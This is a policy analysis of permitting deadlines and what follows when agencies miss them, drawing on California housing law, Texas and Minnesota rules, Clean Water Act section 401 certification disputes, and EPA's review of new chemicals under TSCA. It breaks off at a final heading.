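A missed deadline can go unnoticed for a long time, as a dispute over one house in Santa Barbara shows. A homeowner applied in January 2022 to rebuild on Ferrelo Road. On December 1, city staff found the application complete and exempt from environmental review under CEQA, which gave the city until January 30, 2023, to decide. The design board approved the design on January 17, but the next-door neighbors appealed nine days later. The Permit Streamlining Act doesn't cover appeals, so by the homeowner's count the clock stopped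 with four days left, resumed when the city council rejected the appeal on August 1, and ran out on August 5. The project still lacked the final approval it needed for a building permit.

The city kept reviewing the house for another 17 months. The board gave final approval in April 2024, and the planning commission overturned it 7–0 in June. The board approved resubmitted plans in October, and the neighbors appealed again. On Friday, January 10, 2025, the homeowner's lawyer wrote to the city about the missed deadline. On Monday the city attorney's office agreed that the project was already approved and canceled the commission's next hearing, which was three days away. The city has admitted that no agenda or staff report mentioned the deadline.

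The neighbors sued, in case 25CV00944. They argued that the design approval had met the deadline, and that under *Horn* they should have had notice before the project was approved by default. A judge rejected both arguments in the Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling* (2025), prepared for a hearing on November 19. He reasoned that the city can't split one project into stages and restart the clock at each. He added that deemed approval happens by operation of law, without any exercise of judgment, so due process doesn't require a hearing on it. The neighbors had also already filed three appeals and spoken at many of the project's hearings, which numbered thirteen by the homeowner's count.

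This is a fair answer to these neighbors, who knew about the project from the start, though they lost a vote before a commission that had already sided with them once. It's much less convincing for a neighbor who never heard of a project because the city never scheduled a hearing. AB 130 preserves an agency's duty to give notice and hold a hearing "before acting on a permit application", but that does little for neighbors when the agency never acts. The ruling is tentative and comes from a trial court, so other judges needn't follow it. One of them will probably eventually face a case brought by neighbors who had no notice, which would be close to the one that residents of Muncy Township have brought in Pennsylvania.

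The case also shows that deemed approval can leave it unclear what was approved. The city accepted the plans that the board had approved in October 2024, 14 months after the deadline had passed by the homeowner's count.

### Three other consequences for lateness

The Permit Streamlining Act covers planning approval, which decides whether a project may go on a site. The developer then needs a building permit, for which engineers and fire officials check detailed plans. California sets different consequences for late reviews at this stage.

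Under AB 2234, passed in 2022, a local agency has 15 business days to check whether a housing project's permit application is complete. It then has 30 business days to approve the application or send comments if the project has 25 or fewer homes, and 60 if it has more. The same limits apply to every resubmission. An agency that misses a deadline violates the state's Housing Accountability Act, which allows the applicant or a housing organization to sue, but the permit isn't deemed approved. AB 2234 originally covered only nondiscretionary permits, so it didn't apply to San Francisco's building permits, which are discretionary. A 2023 law, AB 1114, extended the limits to discretionary permits, as the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Post-Entitlement Permitting in San Francisco* (2026) explains.

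The California Legislature's *AB-301 Planning and zoning* (2025) sets a harsher rule for state agencies. If an agency is late on a permit that a housing project needs at this stage, the permit is deemed approved. AB 253 (2025) lets the applicant for a small residential building hire a private professional to check the plans when the city takes too long, though the city still issues the permit.

Deemed approval would be a poor default for building plans, because a structural mistake in an apartment building can kill people. Using a private checker lets the applicant avoid the queue while someone qualified still reads the drawings. The weakness is that the applicant pays the checker, who may want to be hired again. Texas's House Bill 14 also relies on outside reviewers.

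### California's record on delay

*Permit Streamlining Act*, an audit by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, checked whether the city's planning department met the state's deadlines. In a random sample of 19 projects approved in 2001, the median time from the environmental decision to the planning commission's final action was 80 days, against a limit of 60. Only seven of the projects met the limit, and the slowest took 296 days.

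The auditors couldn't include many other projects because the department had no record of when the clock started. Of 43 exempt cases they reviewed, 21 had no recorded date for the environmental decision. About half of 54 files contained no written notice on whether the application was complete. Planners also used the completeness check to ask for things that had little to do with completeness, such as changes to a building's bulk or alternative ideas for parking.

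Under the Act, the 12 late projects might all have counted as approved on day 61 if the city had given proper notice, but the applicants waited for a vote. A developer who claims deemed approval may have to defend it in court before a bank will lend against it. Most of the applicants the auditors interviewed were also agents who dealt with the department regularly and had good reason not to antagonize it.

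San Francisco remained slow for years. It reported to the state that building permits for housing projects with planning approval took an average of 605 days in 2022, compared with 418 in the second-slowest jurisdiction. *Examining Local Law, Policy, and Planning Practice on Development in San Francisco* (2024), a University of California, Berkeley, study, concluded that discretionary approvals had become slower and that the city's practices were inconsistent with the goals of the Permit Streamlining Act.

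More recent figures are better. SF Planning's *Permit Streamlining* reports that average approval times fell 47% between 2022 and 2024. The department credits new legislation and internal changes, including targets stricter than the state's, but the figure doesn't separate their effects. The city's analyst found that building permits for housing issued between January 2024 and August 2025 took a median of 280 days. For those also filed in that period, the median was 114 days.

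The 114-day figure understates typical delay because it covers only recently filed applications and excludes those still pending in August 2025. An application filed in 2024 that needed two years, for example, couldn't be included. The carriers' count of pending antenna applications, by contrast, overstated typical delay. In October 2025 the city had 1,389 housing permit applications for which it had not issued permits, with a median age of 1,491 days. Many of those are probably abandoned, but the city's records don't show how many.

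The analyst couldn't determine whether San Francisco complies with AB 2234's deadlines, because the city doesn't record how long a full round of review takes or how long an application sits with the applicant. Without those records, the deadlines are also difficult to enforce. No department had a median review time above 30 days, and departments usually review applications at the same time. That suggests applicants hold the file for much of the 114 days, revising plans in response to comments. The auditors of the 2001 cases had also complained that nobody could separate the city's delays from the applicants'.

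### What faster approval is worth

The best-known estimate of how faster approval affects housing comes from Los Angeles. *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) tracked 2,677 multifamily projects, with 120,213 homes in total, that the city permitted between January 2010 and November 2022. Approval took an average of 652 days from the first planning or permit application to the building permit. For the projects that were finished, construction took another 863 days on average.

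The paper first estimated how many more homes would have been finished by November 2022 if each project's approval time had been 25% shorter. It kept start dates and construction times the same, and for unfinished projects it drew a likely construction time from a statistical model fitted to the data. The estimate was 8,478 more finished homes, an increase of 11.9%. Cutting only the expected approval time raised the number of finished homes by 10.3%, and cutting only the unpredictable part raised it by 2.2%.

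Faster approval should also make more projects worth starting. In their model, a developer sells a home for price p after x years, spends ζ a year until then, and discounts future money at rate r. The project's present value is

PV = −ζ/r + (p + ζ/r)e^(−rx).

A home that will sell for $600,000, with spending of $100,000 a year and a discount rate of 8%, is worth about $104,000 today as a project if development takes 3.9 years. If approval is 25% faster, development takes about 3.45 years and the project is worth about $154,000. The formula exaggerates the gain because it assumes that spending is the same in a month of waiting for a permit as in a month of construction. But it shows why a delay of a few months can decide whether a project with a thin margin goes ahead.

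Gabriel and Kung estimated this effect by comparing the city's 15 council districts over time. They related the number of new projects in each district to the length and unpredictability of recent approval times there. With the extra projects included, the 25% cut raised housing production by 33%.

The 11.9% estimate is more reliable, but much of it is a one-time gain. If every project finishes five months sooner, the city gets five months of extra completions once, and the yearly total rises permanently only if developers start more projects. The 33% estimate includes those extra starts, but it rests on a correlation. A district whose council member welcomes housing may have both faster approvals and more applications, even if neither causes the other. The data also leave out projects that never received a permit, so they can't show whether faster decisions would have meant more refusals.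 Neither estimate measures the effect of a shot clock, because Gabriel and Kung assumed the 25% cut and did not test whether a deadline could achieve it.

Land prices are another measure of what approval is worth. Some owners in Los Angeles County get a project fully approved and then sell the land with its permits ready to issue. In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) collected listings for 95,724 parcels, of which 5,092 appeared both with and without permits. They compared price changes on parcels that gained permits with price changes on parcels that stayed unapproved. Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50% on average, or $48 per square foot, which is $240,000 on a 5,000-square-foot lot.

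Developers who bought approved land were also about 10 percentage points more likely to finish building within four years than developers of similar projects without approval, who finished 35% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the price comparison, because owners may seek early approval for the projects most likely to succeed.

The premium covers the wait, the expense and trouble of getting permits, and the risk of never getting them. Soltas and Gruber attribute much of it to the wait, which a shot clock might shorten. In the test of defaults, the loss D from blocking a good housing project can therefore be far above the $10,000 used in the earlier example, at least where land is expensive.

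### Texas: 30 days and a list of corrections

Texas cities already had 30 days to act on a plat when the legislature tightened the rules in 2019. Under House Bill 3167, a city must approve a plat, approve it with conditions or disapprove it within 30 days of filing, or the plat counts as approved. A city that disapproves a plat must give its reasons in writing and cite the law behind each one. The applicant has no deadline to respond, but once it does, the city has 15 days to decide again. The city must approve the plat if the response addresses every reason it gave.

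Before HB 3167, a city could send informal comments and wait while the developer's engineer revised the drawings. Now the clock keeps running during revisions, and the city can extend it by up to 30 days only if the applicant asks. Accounts of the law's first years describe cities routinely disapproving plats on the first round, with the staff's comments attached as the reasons. This is plausible because a city has few safe choices when a plat still needs even one correction. It can approve the flawed map, approve it on condition that the engineer fixes it, or disapprove it.

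Suppose a developer files a plat on March 1, 2027. The city disapproves it on March 31 with eleven corrections, the engineer returns the drawings on April 14, and the city approves them by April 29. If the city had sent informal comments instead, the same corrections might have taken as long or much longer, because the second round would have had no 15-day limit. But the developer now has a formal disapproval on record, which may worry a lender or complicate a land purchase that depends on approval by a certain date.

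In 2023, the Texas legislature passed House Bill 3699, which lets a city council or planning commission delegate decisions on plats to staff, so a plat needn't wait for the next public meeting. The bill also treats a plat as filed only when the application is complete and the fees are paid, so an incomplete file doesn't use up the 30 days. Both changes give cities less reason to disapprove plats routinely to meet the deadline. House Bill 14, passed the same year, does less to discourage this practice, because applicants can turn to an outside reviewer only if the city misses its deadline, and a city that disapproves on day 30 has met it.

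Measuring how common these disapprovals became, rather than relying on anecdotes, would require the share of plats disapproved in the first round before and after September 2019, along with the total days from filing to final approval. If disapprovals rose sharply while total time stayed level or fell, the law mostly led reviewers to call a request for corrections a disapproval.

### Minnesota: an extension the city can take alone

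Minnesota's 60-day rule, section 15.99 of the state's statutes, differs from the Texas law by letting the city extend the deadline without the applicant's consent. To do so, the city must write to the applicant before the first 60 days end, give its reasons and say how long it expects to need, up to another 60 days. Any further extension requires the applicant's agreement. If the city tells the applicant within 15 business days of receiving a request that something is missing, the 60 days start only when the applicant has supplied everything.

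A Minnesota planner who has not finished reviewing an application by day 55 can extend the deadline, which is easier than refusing the application. The review can therefore take 120 days instead of 60 whenever the city is busy, although the applicant gets a written explanation and a new deadline. Denials issued only to avoid deemed approval should be rarer in Minnesota than in Texas, and any that occur should cluster just before day 120.

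The law also requires written reasons for a refusal, but the courts have enforced this less strictly than the deadline. In *Hans Hagen Homes v. City of Minnetrista* (2007), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a city's timely vote to refuse a request stood even though the city hadn't given the developer written reasons by the deadline. Lowhill Township in Pennsylvania, by contrast, lost its warehouse cases over similar failures. A Minnesota city that gives no reasons still risks having its refusal overturned, because courts there have long presumed that an unexplained zoning refusal is arbitrary, but the applicant has to sue to benefit from that presumption.

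The court has also limited what an applicant can gain when a city misses the deadline. In *Breza v. City of Minnetrista* (2006), a landowner wanted an exemption to fill a wetland, and the city did not respond in time. State law allowed the city to exempt only a small area, and the court held that the deemed approval covered only that area. Other states could sensibly copy this limit, since it stops an applicant from gaining through delay what no official could have granted. But in *500, LLC v. City of Minneapolis* (2013), the court read the rule's scope broadly, holding that it covers an application under a city's historic-preservation ordinance.

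### Are defensive denials common?

Of the three states, only California explicitly bans agencies from refusing a project in order to meet the deadline, and it requires every refusal to state some other reason. The ban probably deters only careless officials. A planner who wants to stop the clock can nearly always find a genuine defect in a large set of plans, and it would be hard to prove in court that the deadline was the real motive.

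The San Francisco audit can't show how often defensive denials happened, because all 19 projects in its sample won approval. The department missed the deadline on most of them and approved them anyway, as one would expect when missing a deadline had few consequences for the city. AB 130 has since made those consequences real, so comparing California's refusal rates before and after June 2025 would be a good test, especially for projects close to their deadline. If refusals haven't risen, the worry about defensive denials has been overdone, at least for housing.

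The best reason to think that deadlines lead to more formal refusals comes from Texas, but Texas law also limits the harm to applicants. A refusal does little harm if the applicant can correct the plans and get a quick second decision on the same points. It does much more if the applicant must file again, pay again and face new objections. The same distinction matters for last-day refusals of antenna permits, and when state water agencies refuse applications "without prejudice" and invite the applicant to refile.

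In the earlier $100,000 example, each defensive denial cost $9,800, more than the $7,800 that deemed approval saved on each application it rescued. If a denial only delays the project by a month, which might cost a good applicant $1,000, the average cost per denial falls to $980. Deemed approval then saves more than it costs unless it leads to about eight or more defensive denials for each application it rescues.

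Routine disapprovals in Texas look more like requests for corrections under another name than like lost projects, though this judgment rests on how the law works rather than on counts. Legislators should worry at least as much about reviewers who never refuse an application but keep sending it back. Under AB 2234 a city meets its deadline by sending comments, and the law sets no limit on the number of rounds. Of 1,371 San Francisco building permits filed and issued between January 2024 and September 2025, 213 needed five or more rounds of review, including four that needed 17, and a count of refusals would miss all of them.

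## Water-quality certification: one year or the state loses its say

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives a state at most one year to judge how a federally licensed project will affect its water, and a state that takes longer loses its say. But a reviewer can delay a decision past even a deadline set by Congress by repeatedly sending the application back. One irrigation district in Northern California asked for a judgment on its dams in 2011 and was still in court over it in 2025.

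### What a late state gives up

Anyone who needs a federal license or permit for an activity that may cause a discharge into American waters must first ask the state where the discharge begins to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards. The requirement applies to the dams and gas pipelines that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses, to bridges that need a Coast Guard permit, and to dredging and filling that need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Some tribes have the same power as states.

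A state can certify the project, certify it with conditions, refuse, or waive its review. A refusal blocks the federal license, and any conditions become binding terms of it. If the state "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable time, which can't exceed one year, it waives its review.

Waiver is milder than deemed approval because FERC must still review the project before granting a federal license. FERC can adopt the conditions the state wanted, but it treats them as recommendations and can reject them. In the test of defaults, this second review lowers H, the loss from letting a harmful project through. But FERC is an energy regulator, and its licenses for dams last 30 to 50 years.

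The year is a maximum. From 1971 until 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes the rules for certification, treated six months as the usual period. The Corps' regulations allow a waiver after 60 days, though many of its districts have given states longer, according to EPA's *Economic Analysis for the Final Clean Water Act Section 401* (2023). FERC gives the full year.

The statute doesn't provide for pausing the clock or checking that an application is complete. The clock starts when the state receives a request, even if a study is missing. States found two substitutes, and in 2018 the federal appeals court in New York suggested both to a state agency worried about incomplete applications. The agency could ask the applicant to withdraw and resubmit the request, or it could deny the request "without prejudice", which leaves the applicant free to apply again.

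### Withdrawing and refiling

An applicant whose year is nearly over may prefer to withdraw and refile its request rather than be refused. The state then treats the refiled request as starting a new year. On the Klamath River, in California and Oregon, this went on for more than a decade. The power company PacifiCorp ran a series of dams there under a 1954 license that expired in 2006, and it asked both states for certification that year. In 2010 the company, the states and other parties signed a settlement that aimed to decommission dams by 2020. The states agreed to hold off on their reviews, and PacifiCorp agreed to withdraw and refile as needed to prevent a waiver. Each year it sent a one-page letter withdrawing and resubmitting the same request.

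The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, hadn't signed the settlement. In 2012 it asked FERC to find that the states had waived. FERC refused because it counted each letter as a new request. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the tribe in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), holding that the resubmissions "were not new requests at all", so the year had run out long before. PacifiCorp's request had been complete for more than a decade, so the states weren't waiting for a study. The court left open how different a request must be to start a new year. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*.

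The clock failed on the Klamath because the applicant also had reason to want the delay. When a dam's license expires, FERC must issue annual licenses on the old terms until it decides on a new one, so PacifiCorp could keep operating under conditions from 1954. The D.C. Circuit later suggested in *Turlock Irrigation District and Modesto Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022) that PacifiCorp may have been hoping for federal money before it had to take dams out of service. The threat of waiver protects an applicant from a slow state, but it does little for people downstream if the applicant and the state both prefer to wait. The tribe needed almost seven years to get its ruling.

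FERC then began to find waivers elsewhere in California. In a 2019 case about the Placer County Water Agency, emails showed that state staff had prompted the applicant to withdraw and resubmit its request shortly before the deadline.

Appeals courts have read the Klamath ruling narrowly. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit overturned FERC's finding that North Carolina had waived its authority over a small hydropower project. It said that in the Klamath case, a written agreement had obliged the states to take no action year after year. It held that routine letters from a state to an applicant don't prove that the two coordinated a delay. In *Cal. State Water Res. Control Bd. v. FERC* (2022), the Ninth Circuit overturned more of FERC's waiver findings, including the one for the dams in Northern California.

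### One relicensing in dates

Those dams are part of the Yuba-Bear project, which the Nevada Irrigation District runs. FERC's predecessor licensed the project in 1963, and the license expired in 2013, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Nevada Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025).

| Date | What happened | The one-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The district asks California's water board for certification. The board replies that the state's environmental review must come first. | Starts |
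| Following years | The district withdraws and refiles as each deadline approaches. | Restarts each time |
| 2019 | The board refuses without prejudice because the review is still unfinished. | Met, if each refiling counts as a new request |
| April 2020 | FERC finds that the board and the district coordinated the refilings. | Missed, so the state has waived |
| August 2022 | The Ninth Circuit finds too little evidence of coordination. | Back to FERC |
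| February 2024 | FERC rejects the district's renewed claim of waiver. | Met |
| July 2025 | The D.C. Circuit upholds FERC. | Met |

The review took eight years to reach a refusal, and the litigation took another five. The district caused much of the delay in the review because it never finished the materials the state required. The board answered each refiling with a letter that acknowledged it, repeated what was missing and set a new deadline. The district later produced emails from a board employee and an affidavit from a consultant as further evidence of coordination, but FERC declined to reopen the record, partly because the district could have supplied them much earlier. The district said it had misfiled the emails.

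FERC also doubted that the board had a motive to stall. Annual licenses presumably protect a river less than a new license would, so a state that cares about its water has reason to finish its review. The court agreed and treated the eventual refusal as a sign that the board had been ready to act all along.

The law firm Troutman notes that no court since the Klamath case has found enough evidence of a coordinated scheme. Coordination is a poor test of whether a state delayed unreasonably, because the delay is just as long without it. A state may lose its authority if an email shows that an official asked the applicant to withdraw, but it keeps that authority if the applicant withdraws because it expects a refusal.

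### Refusing without prejudice

The Turlock and Modesto irrigation districts own two hydropower projects on California's Tuolumne River. They asked the same board for certification on January 26, 2018. The board refused without prejudice on January 24, 2019, after 363 days and one day before the Klamath ruling. It said that the districts hadn't begun the state environmental review, which was their responsibility, and that FERC hadn't finished its own environmental study. In April the districts sent essentially the same requests. The board refused again after 364 days, for the same reasons.

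The districts applied a third time in July 2020. In October they asked FERC to declare that the board had waived, and in November they withdrew their applications. The board certified both projects anyway in January 2021, with some 45 conditions. By then California had changed its law to let the board certify before the state review was complete. If the board had waived, FERC could have ignored any of those conditions.

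The D.C. Circuit agreed with FERC that the board hadn't waived its authority to certify. The Clean Water Act requires a state to act within a year, and a refusal counts as acting because it stops FERC from issuing the license. The districts argued that only a refusal on the merits should count, since a state could otherwise refuse forever. Their lawyers raised the prospect of a hundred-year delay at oral argument, according to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *D.C. Court Denies Waiver of Clean Water Act* (2022).

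The court saw at least as great a danger in the districts' own rule, under which an applicant could file without the necessary documents and wait for the year to end. The state would then have to certify a project it couldn't assess or lose its power over the project. The FCC's antenna rules reduce this danger by letting a city stop the clock, but section 401 doesn't let a state do so.

FERC conceded that courts might one day treat repeated refusals as equivalent to the Klamath scheme, particularly if they rested on no substantive conclusion. Commissioner Danly dissented in *Commissioner James Danly Statement* because he considered the two practices essentially the same.

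The timing of the Tuolumne refusals makes them look more like defensive denials than anything in the housing record. The board issued both in the last two days of its one-year limit and stated that it hadn't judged the technical merits. But the districts could have removed one of the two obstacles by starting the review. The larger problem is that a state water agency gets another year to decide after a refusal. A Texas city gets only 15 days once a developer answers its objections to a plat. Still, a refusal is better for an applicant than a withdrawal in one respect, because the applicant has a decision to challenge.

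Once a state has acted on a certification request, it can't later waive its authority as part of a bargain. Maryland certified the Conowingo Dam on the Susquehanna River, then tried to withdraw the certification and waive its authority in a settlement with the dam's operator. The D.C. Circuit threw out the resulting license (*Waterkeepers Chesapeake v. FERC*, 2022, via Justia).

### How often states refuse, waive or run late

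EPA has no national count of certifications, refusals or waivers. For its 2023 rule, EPA collected what states had published or reported, and refusals were rare. New York handled about 4,000 requests a year and refused an average of eight. Oregon refused either five or eleven between 1999 and 2020, depending on which of two letters is right. Wisconsin hadn't refused certification for a FERC-regulated dam in over 30 years. It had certified 41 and waived its review of 43.

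EPA staff also read 183 decisions from seven agencies that post them online. They found 176 certifications with conditions, four without, two refusals and one waiver. The sample is too narrow to represent the country, and it would miss most cases that ended without a decision, because a state has nothing to post if it waives by letting the year expire or if the applicant withdraws.

Most of the 14 states that reported their review times decide within 60 to 90 days. North Carolina decided more than 90% of about 2,250 applications in under 60 days between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Only 32 took longer than six months, and the state spent over four of those months waiting for the applicant. Tennessee took an average of 205 days to process an individual permit when counted from the first request, and 85 days when counted from a complete request.

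Dates in a small set of posted decisions, mostly from San Diego's water board and Washington State, show the same split. The median time from request to decision was 178 days across 61 documents. For the 24 that also included the date the request became complete, the median was 152 days from the initial request to a complete one, and 84 days from a complete request to a decision. EPA ran quality checks and found the data too unreliable to use in writing the rule, but the data fit what the states reported.

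Delays are worse for dams. When the parties filed their briefs in the Klamath case, 27 of the 43 license applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than a decade. Like the wireless carriers' count of pending antennas, this count overstates the typical wait, and it doesn't separate slow states from applicants who hadn't finished their studies or, like PacifiCorp, had agreed to wait. FERC issues about 44 licenses a year for hydropower and major gas pipelines, out of roughly 3,500 individual federal licenses and permits that may need certification, so the fight over the one-year limit mostly concerns a little over 1% of cases, including some of the largest projects.

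### Three EPA rules in six years

EPA's 2020 rule barred states from asking an applicant to withdraw and resubmit a request. It also set a fixed list of what a request must contain and limited the state's review to the discharge itself. The 2023 rule took no position on withdrawals, let states require additional water-quality information, and widened the review to the effects of the whole activity, such as erosion from building a pipeline. It set a default review period of six months, but the state and the federal agency could agree on a different period of up to a year. EPA couldn't tell whether the 2020 ban had reduced withdrawals more than the court rulings already had.

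In January 2026, EPA proposed to reverse course again in *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026). It announced the final rule on December 2. The rule bars states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit requests, applies the same information requirements to every request, and again limits review to the discharge (EPA, 2026). It appeared in the Federal Register on December 4 and takes effect on February 2, 2027, as reported in ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026).

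The ban on asking applicants to withdraw will probably change little by itself. In the California cases that reached the appeals courts, applicants withdrew without any proven request from the state, and EPA mentioned no limit on refusals without prejudice in its announcement. States that can't get a withdrawal will probably refuse more often in the last days of the one-year limit. EPA expected in 2023 that giving states more say over the timetable would reduce refusals for lack of time, so a tighter timetable should increase them. A rise in refusals after February would therefore be weak evidence that states had become stricter about water.

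The single checklist may matter more, because the year starts when the state receives a complete request. If the list leaves out a study the state needs, the state must get it during that year. A future administration could rewrite the list, as EPA did in 2023. A permitting bill called BAAJA would cut section 401 in the statute itself. Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026) opposes those cuts.

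### Should the year be a hard limit?

Supporters of a hard limit argue that states use certification to stall projects they dislike. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin accuses some states of blocking or delaying projects for reasons unrelated to water. FERC told the court in the Klamath case that holding federal licensing hostage this way had become common. The argument is strongest for a new pipeline, whose owner has no old license to operate under and earns nothing until construction ends. It is weaker for an existing dam, which keeps producing power during the review.

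The California State Water Resources Control Board (2026) replied that EPA hadn't identified any specific example of a problem with the 2023 rule. States also say they depend on documents they can't produce themselves. Maine refused certification to the hydropower company Brookfield without prejudice in October 2022. According to *Brookfield White Pine Hydro LLC v. FERC*, the state lacked a federal fisheries agency's opinion on Atlantic salmon and FERC's supplemental environmental study, both unfinished, as well as Brookfield's studies of downstream passage, which the company had given to the fisheries agency but not to Maine. Under a hard limit with no refusals for missing information, Maine would have had to certify without the salmon opinion or lose its power to set binding conditions for decades.

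That penalty is out of proportion for an existing dam, where another few months do the owner little harm. A better rule would stop the clock while the state waits for a document it has named, and give it a short, fixed time to decide once the document arrives. This seems realistic, since North Carolina decided its 32 slowest applications an average of 21 days after it had everything it needed.

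## New industrial chemicals before and after the 2016 change in US law

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that notified EPA of a new industrial chemical could start making it 90 days later unless EPA stepped in. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait for EPA's decision, however long that takes. The agency and the 90-day review limit stayed the same, so the change offers a rare chance to compare the two rules, although Congress changed several other things in the same law.

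### The 1976 rule

Under the old law, a company that notified EPA of a new chemical had to wait for a set period and could then go ahead unless EPA had stepped in. American drug trials still start this way, after 30 days. To stop or limit a new chemical, EPA had to determine that it posed an unreasonable risk and take action against that risk, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

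EPA told the auditors that it had made formal determinations on about 20% of notices before 2016. *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff* (2026) gives the same share for formal risk assessments. Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. The other 80% of new chemicals went on the market without a formal assessment. She says staff took a quick look at some of these and felt confident they were safe, but didn't know enough about others to be sure before the 90 days ran out.

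She doesn't say how many chemicals fell into each group. The old rule gave EPA no reason to keep count, because a chemical that a toxicologist had reviewed and passed reached the market in the same way as one that nobody had reviewed.

### The rule since 2016

A company must still notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts production. It has to hand over what it knows about the chemical's effects, but it doesn't generally have to run new tests first. EPA must then make one of three findings, under the current text of section 5 on GovInfo:

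| EPA's finding | What EPA must do | When production can start |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish a statement of the finding | At once, even before day 90 |
| EPA has too little information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or large-scale production would bring substantial exposure or release | Issue an order limiting or banning it | After the review period, within the terms of the order |
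| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Limit or ban it by order or rule | Only within those limits, if at all |

Suppose EPA receives a notice on March 1, 2027. The 90-day review period ends on May 30. If EPA finds on April 1 that the chemical isn't likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start that day. If EPA wants to restrict the chemical because the agency lacks information, it must issue an order at least 45 days before the period ends, so by April 15. EPA can extend the period for good cause by up to 90 days in total, to August 28, but it must publish its reasons, and the extension can be challenged in court.

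Under the 1976 rule, the company could have started at the end of May if EPA had not acted. Now EPA still has to decide before the company can start, and the only penalty for missing the deadline is that EPA must refund the fee. A 2018 rule set the fee for a new-chemical notice at $16,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. EPA can keep the money if it certifies that the company left out required information or unduly delayed the review. The refund does little for a company that has lost a year of sales, and it takes money from an office that is already behind.

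### Suspending the clock

EPA rarely has to consider a refund, because its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day review period. Agency officials told GAO that they obtained suspensions in almost all the cases that ran long, so they don't consider those deadlines missed. EPA searched its records from June 2016 to July 2022 for reviews that had run over without a suspension and found 22, which it attributed to data-entry errors. Twenty were late by a week or less.

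By the time of the audit, EPA had used its formal power to extend a review only once, after the government shutdown of early 2019. A formal extension requires published reasons and exposes EPA to a lawsuit, while a suspension needs only the company's consent. Companies have good reason to consent, because if they refuse, EPA may find that it has too little information and issue a restrictive order. If EPA misses the deadline, the company gets its fee back but still can't produce the chemical. Dam owners in California withdrew and refiled their applications for a similar reason, though they could keep running their dams in the meantime.

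### Review times and outcomes

GAO counted calendar days from receipt to decision, including days when the review was suspended. In most years since 2016, EPA finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. The last three columns give the number of chemicals with each outcome.

| Year finished | 90 days or less | 91–180 days | Over 180 days | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Barred until the company supplies information |
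|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from June 22) | 66% | 29% | 5% | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% | 39 | 277 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% | 56 | 149 | 2 |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% | 239 | 53 | 0 |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% | 130 | 103 | 4 |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% | 36 | 48 | 1 |
| 2022 (to May 16) | 0% | 10% | 90% | 4 | 16 | 0 |

The 2016 row is misleading because it covers only about six months, which is too short for slow reviews to finish. The later rows are less misleading, but they group reviews by the year EPA finished them, so a year that staff spend clearing old files looks slow even if new files are moving faster. But some files did wait for years. A tenth of the notices EPA received in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

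There has been little sign of improvement since then. EPA's backlog of section 5 submissions, which include requests for exemptions as well as full notices, fell from 584 in January 2026 to 571 on June 1, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). At that rate, EPA would need about 18 years to clear it. EPA also finished fewer reviews in 2025 than in 2024, according to Freedhoff, who blames a shortage of resources under four administrations rather than the current leadership.

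### How much of the delay comes from the default

Before 2016, EPA could hardly miss a deadline, because a chemical it had not acted on could go on the market when the review period ended. Part of the apparent collapse in on-time reviews after 2016 therefore comes from a change in what counts as finishing a review.

EPA's workload also changed, from making formal determinations on about a fifth of notices to making them on every notice. During the negotiations, EPA had advised Congress that the new provisions would mostly write its existing practice into law, but career staff told Freedhoff they were shocked when they read the result.

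GAO found that the office that reviews new and existing chemicals grew from about 300 full-time positions in 2018 to 305 in 2022, when it estimated that it needed 374. The 2016 law had also given the office deadlines for studying chemicals already on the market, and a 2020 reorganization permanently moved about 15% of the new-chemicals reviewers to that work. Gersen and O'Connell had warned of this kind of side effect, although here both kinds of work had deadlines and EPA missed most of those deadlines. By June 2022, the new-chemicals division had two human health assessors, who are essential to finishing a review.

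Suppose EPA receives 500 notices a year and has the staff for 100 formal reviews. Under the old rule, it reviews 100 chemicals, the other 400 go on the market without a formal review, and nobody waits. Under the new rule, it decides 100, and 400 companies are still waiting at the end of the year. After two years, 800 are waiting. The same shortage of reviewers exposes the public to unreviewed chemicals under the old default and delays companies under the new one.

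Congress could have reversed the default without adding so much work by requiring a written clearance for every chemical but letting EPA base it on the quick review that staff had previously considered sufficient. Companies would probably have waited far less. The default may still have slowed EPA more than the workload alone would have, because a late review now has so little consequence for the agency, but these figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

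The default explains even less about how strict EPA has been. Under the same statute, EPA allowed 12% of the chemicals it reviewed in 2017 to go on the market without restrictions, 82% in 2019 and 42% in 2021. The mix of chemicals may have varied, but swings that large suggest a lot depends on how officials interpret the law. The reversal did directly stop chemicals subject to full review from going on the market just because EPA ran out of time.

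### Is the new rule safer?

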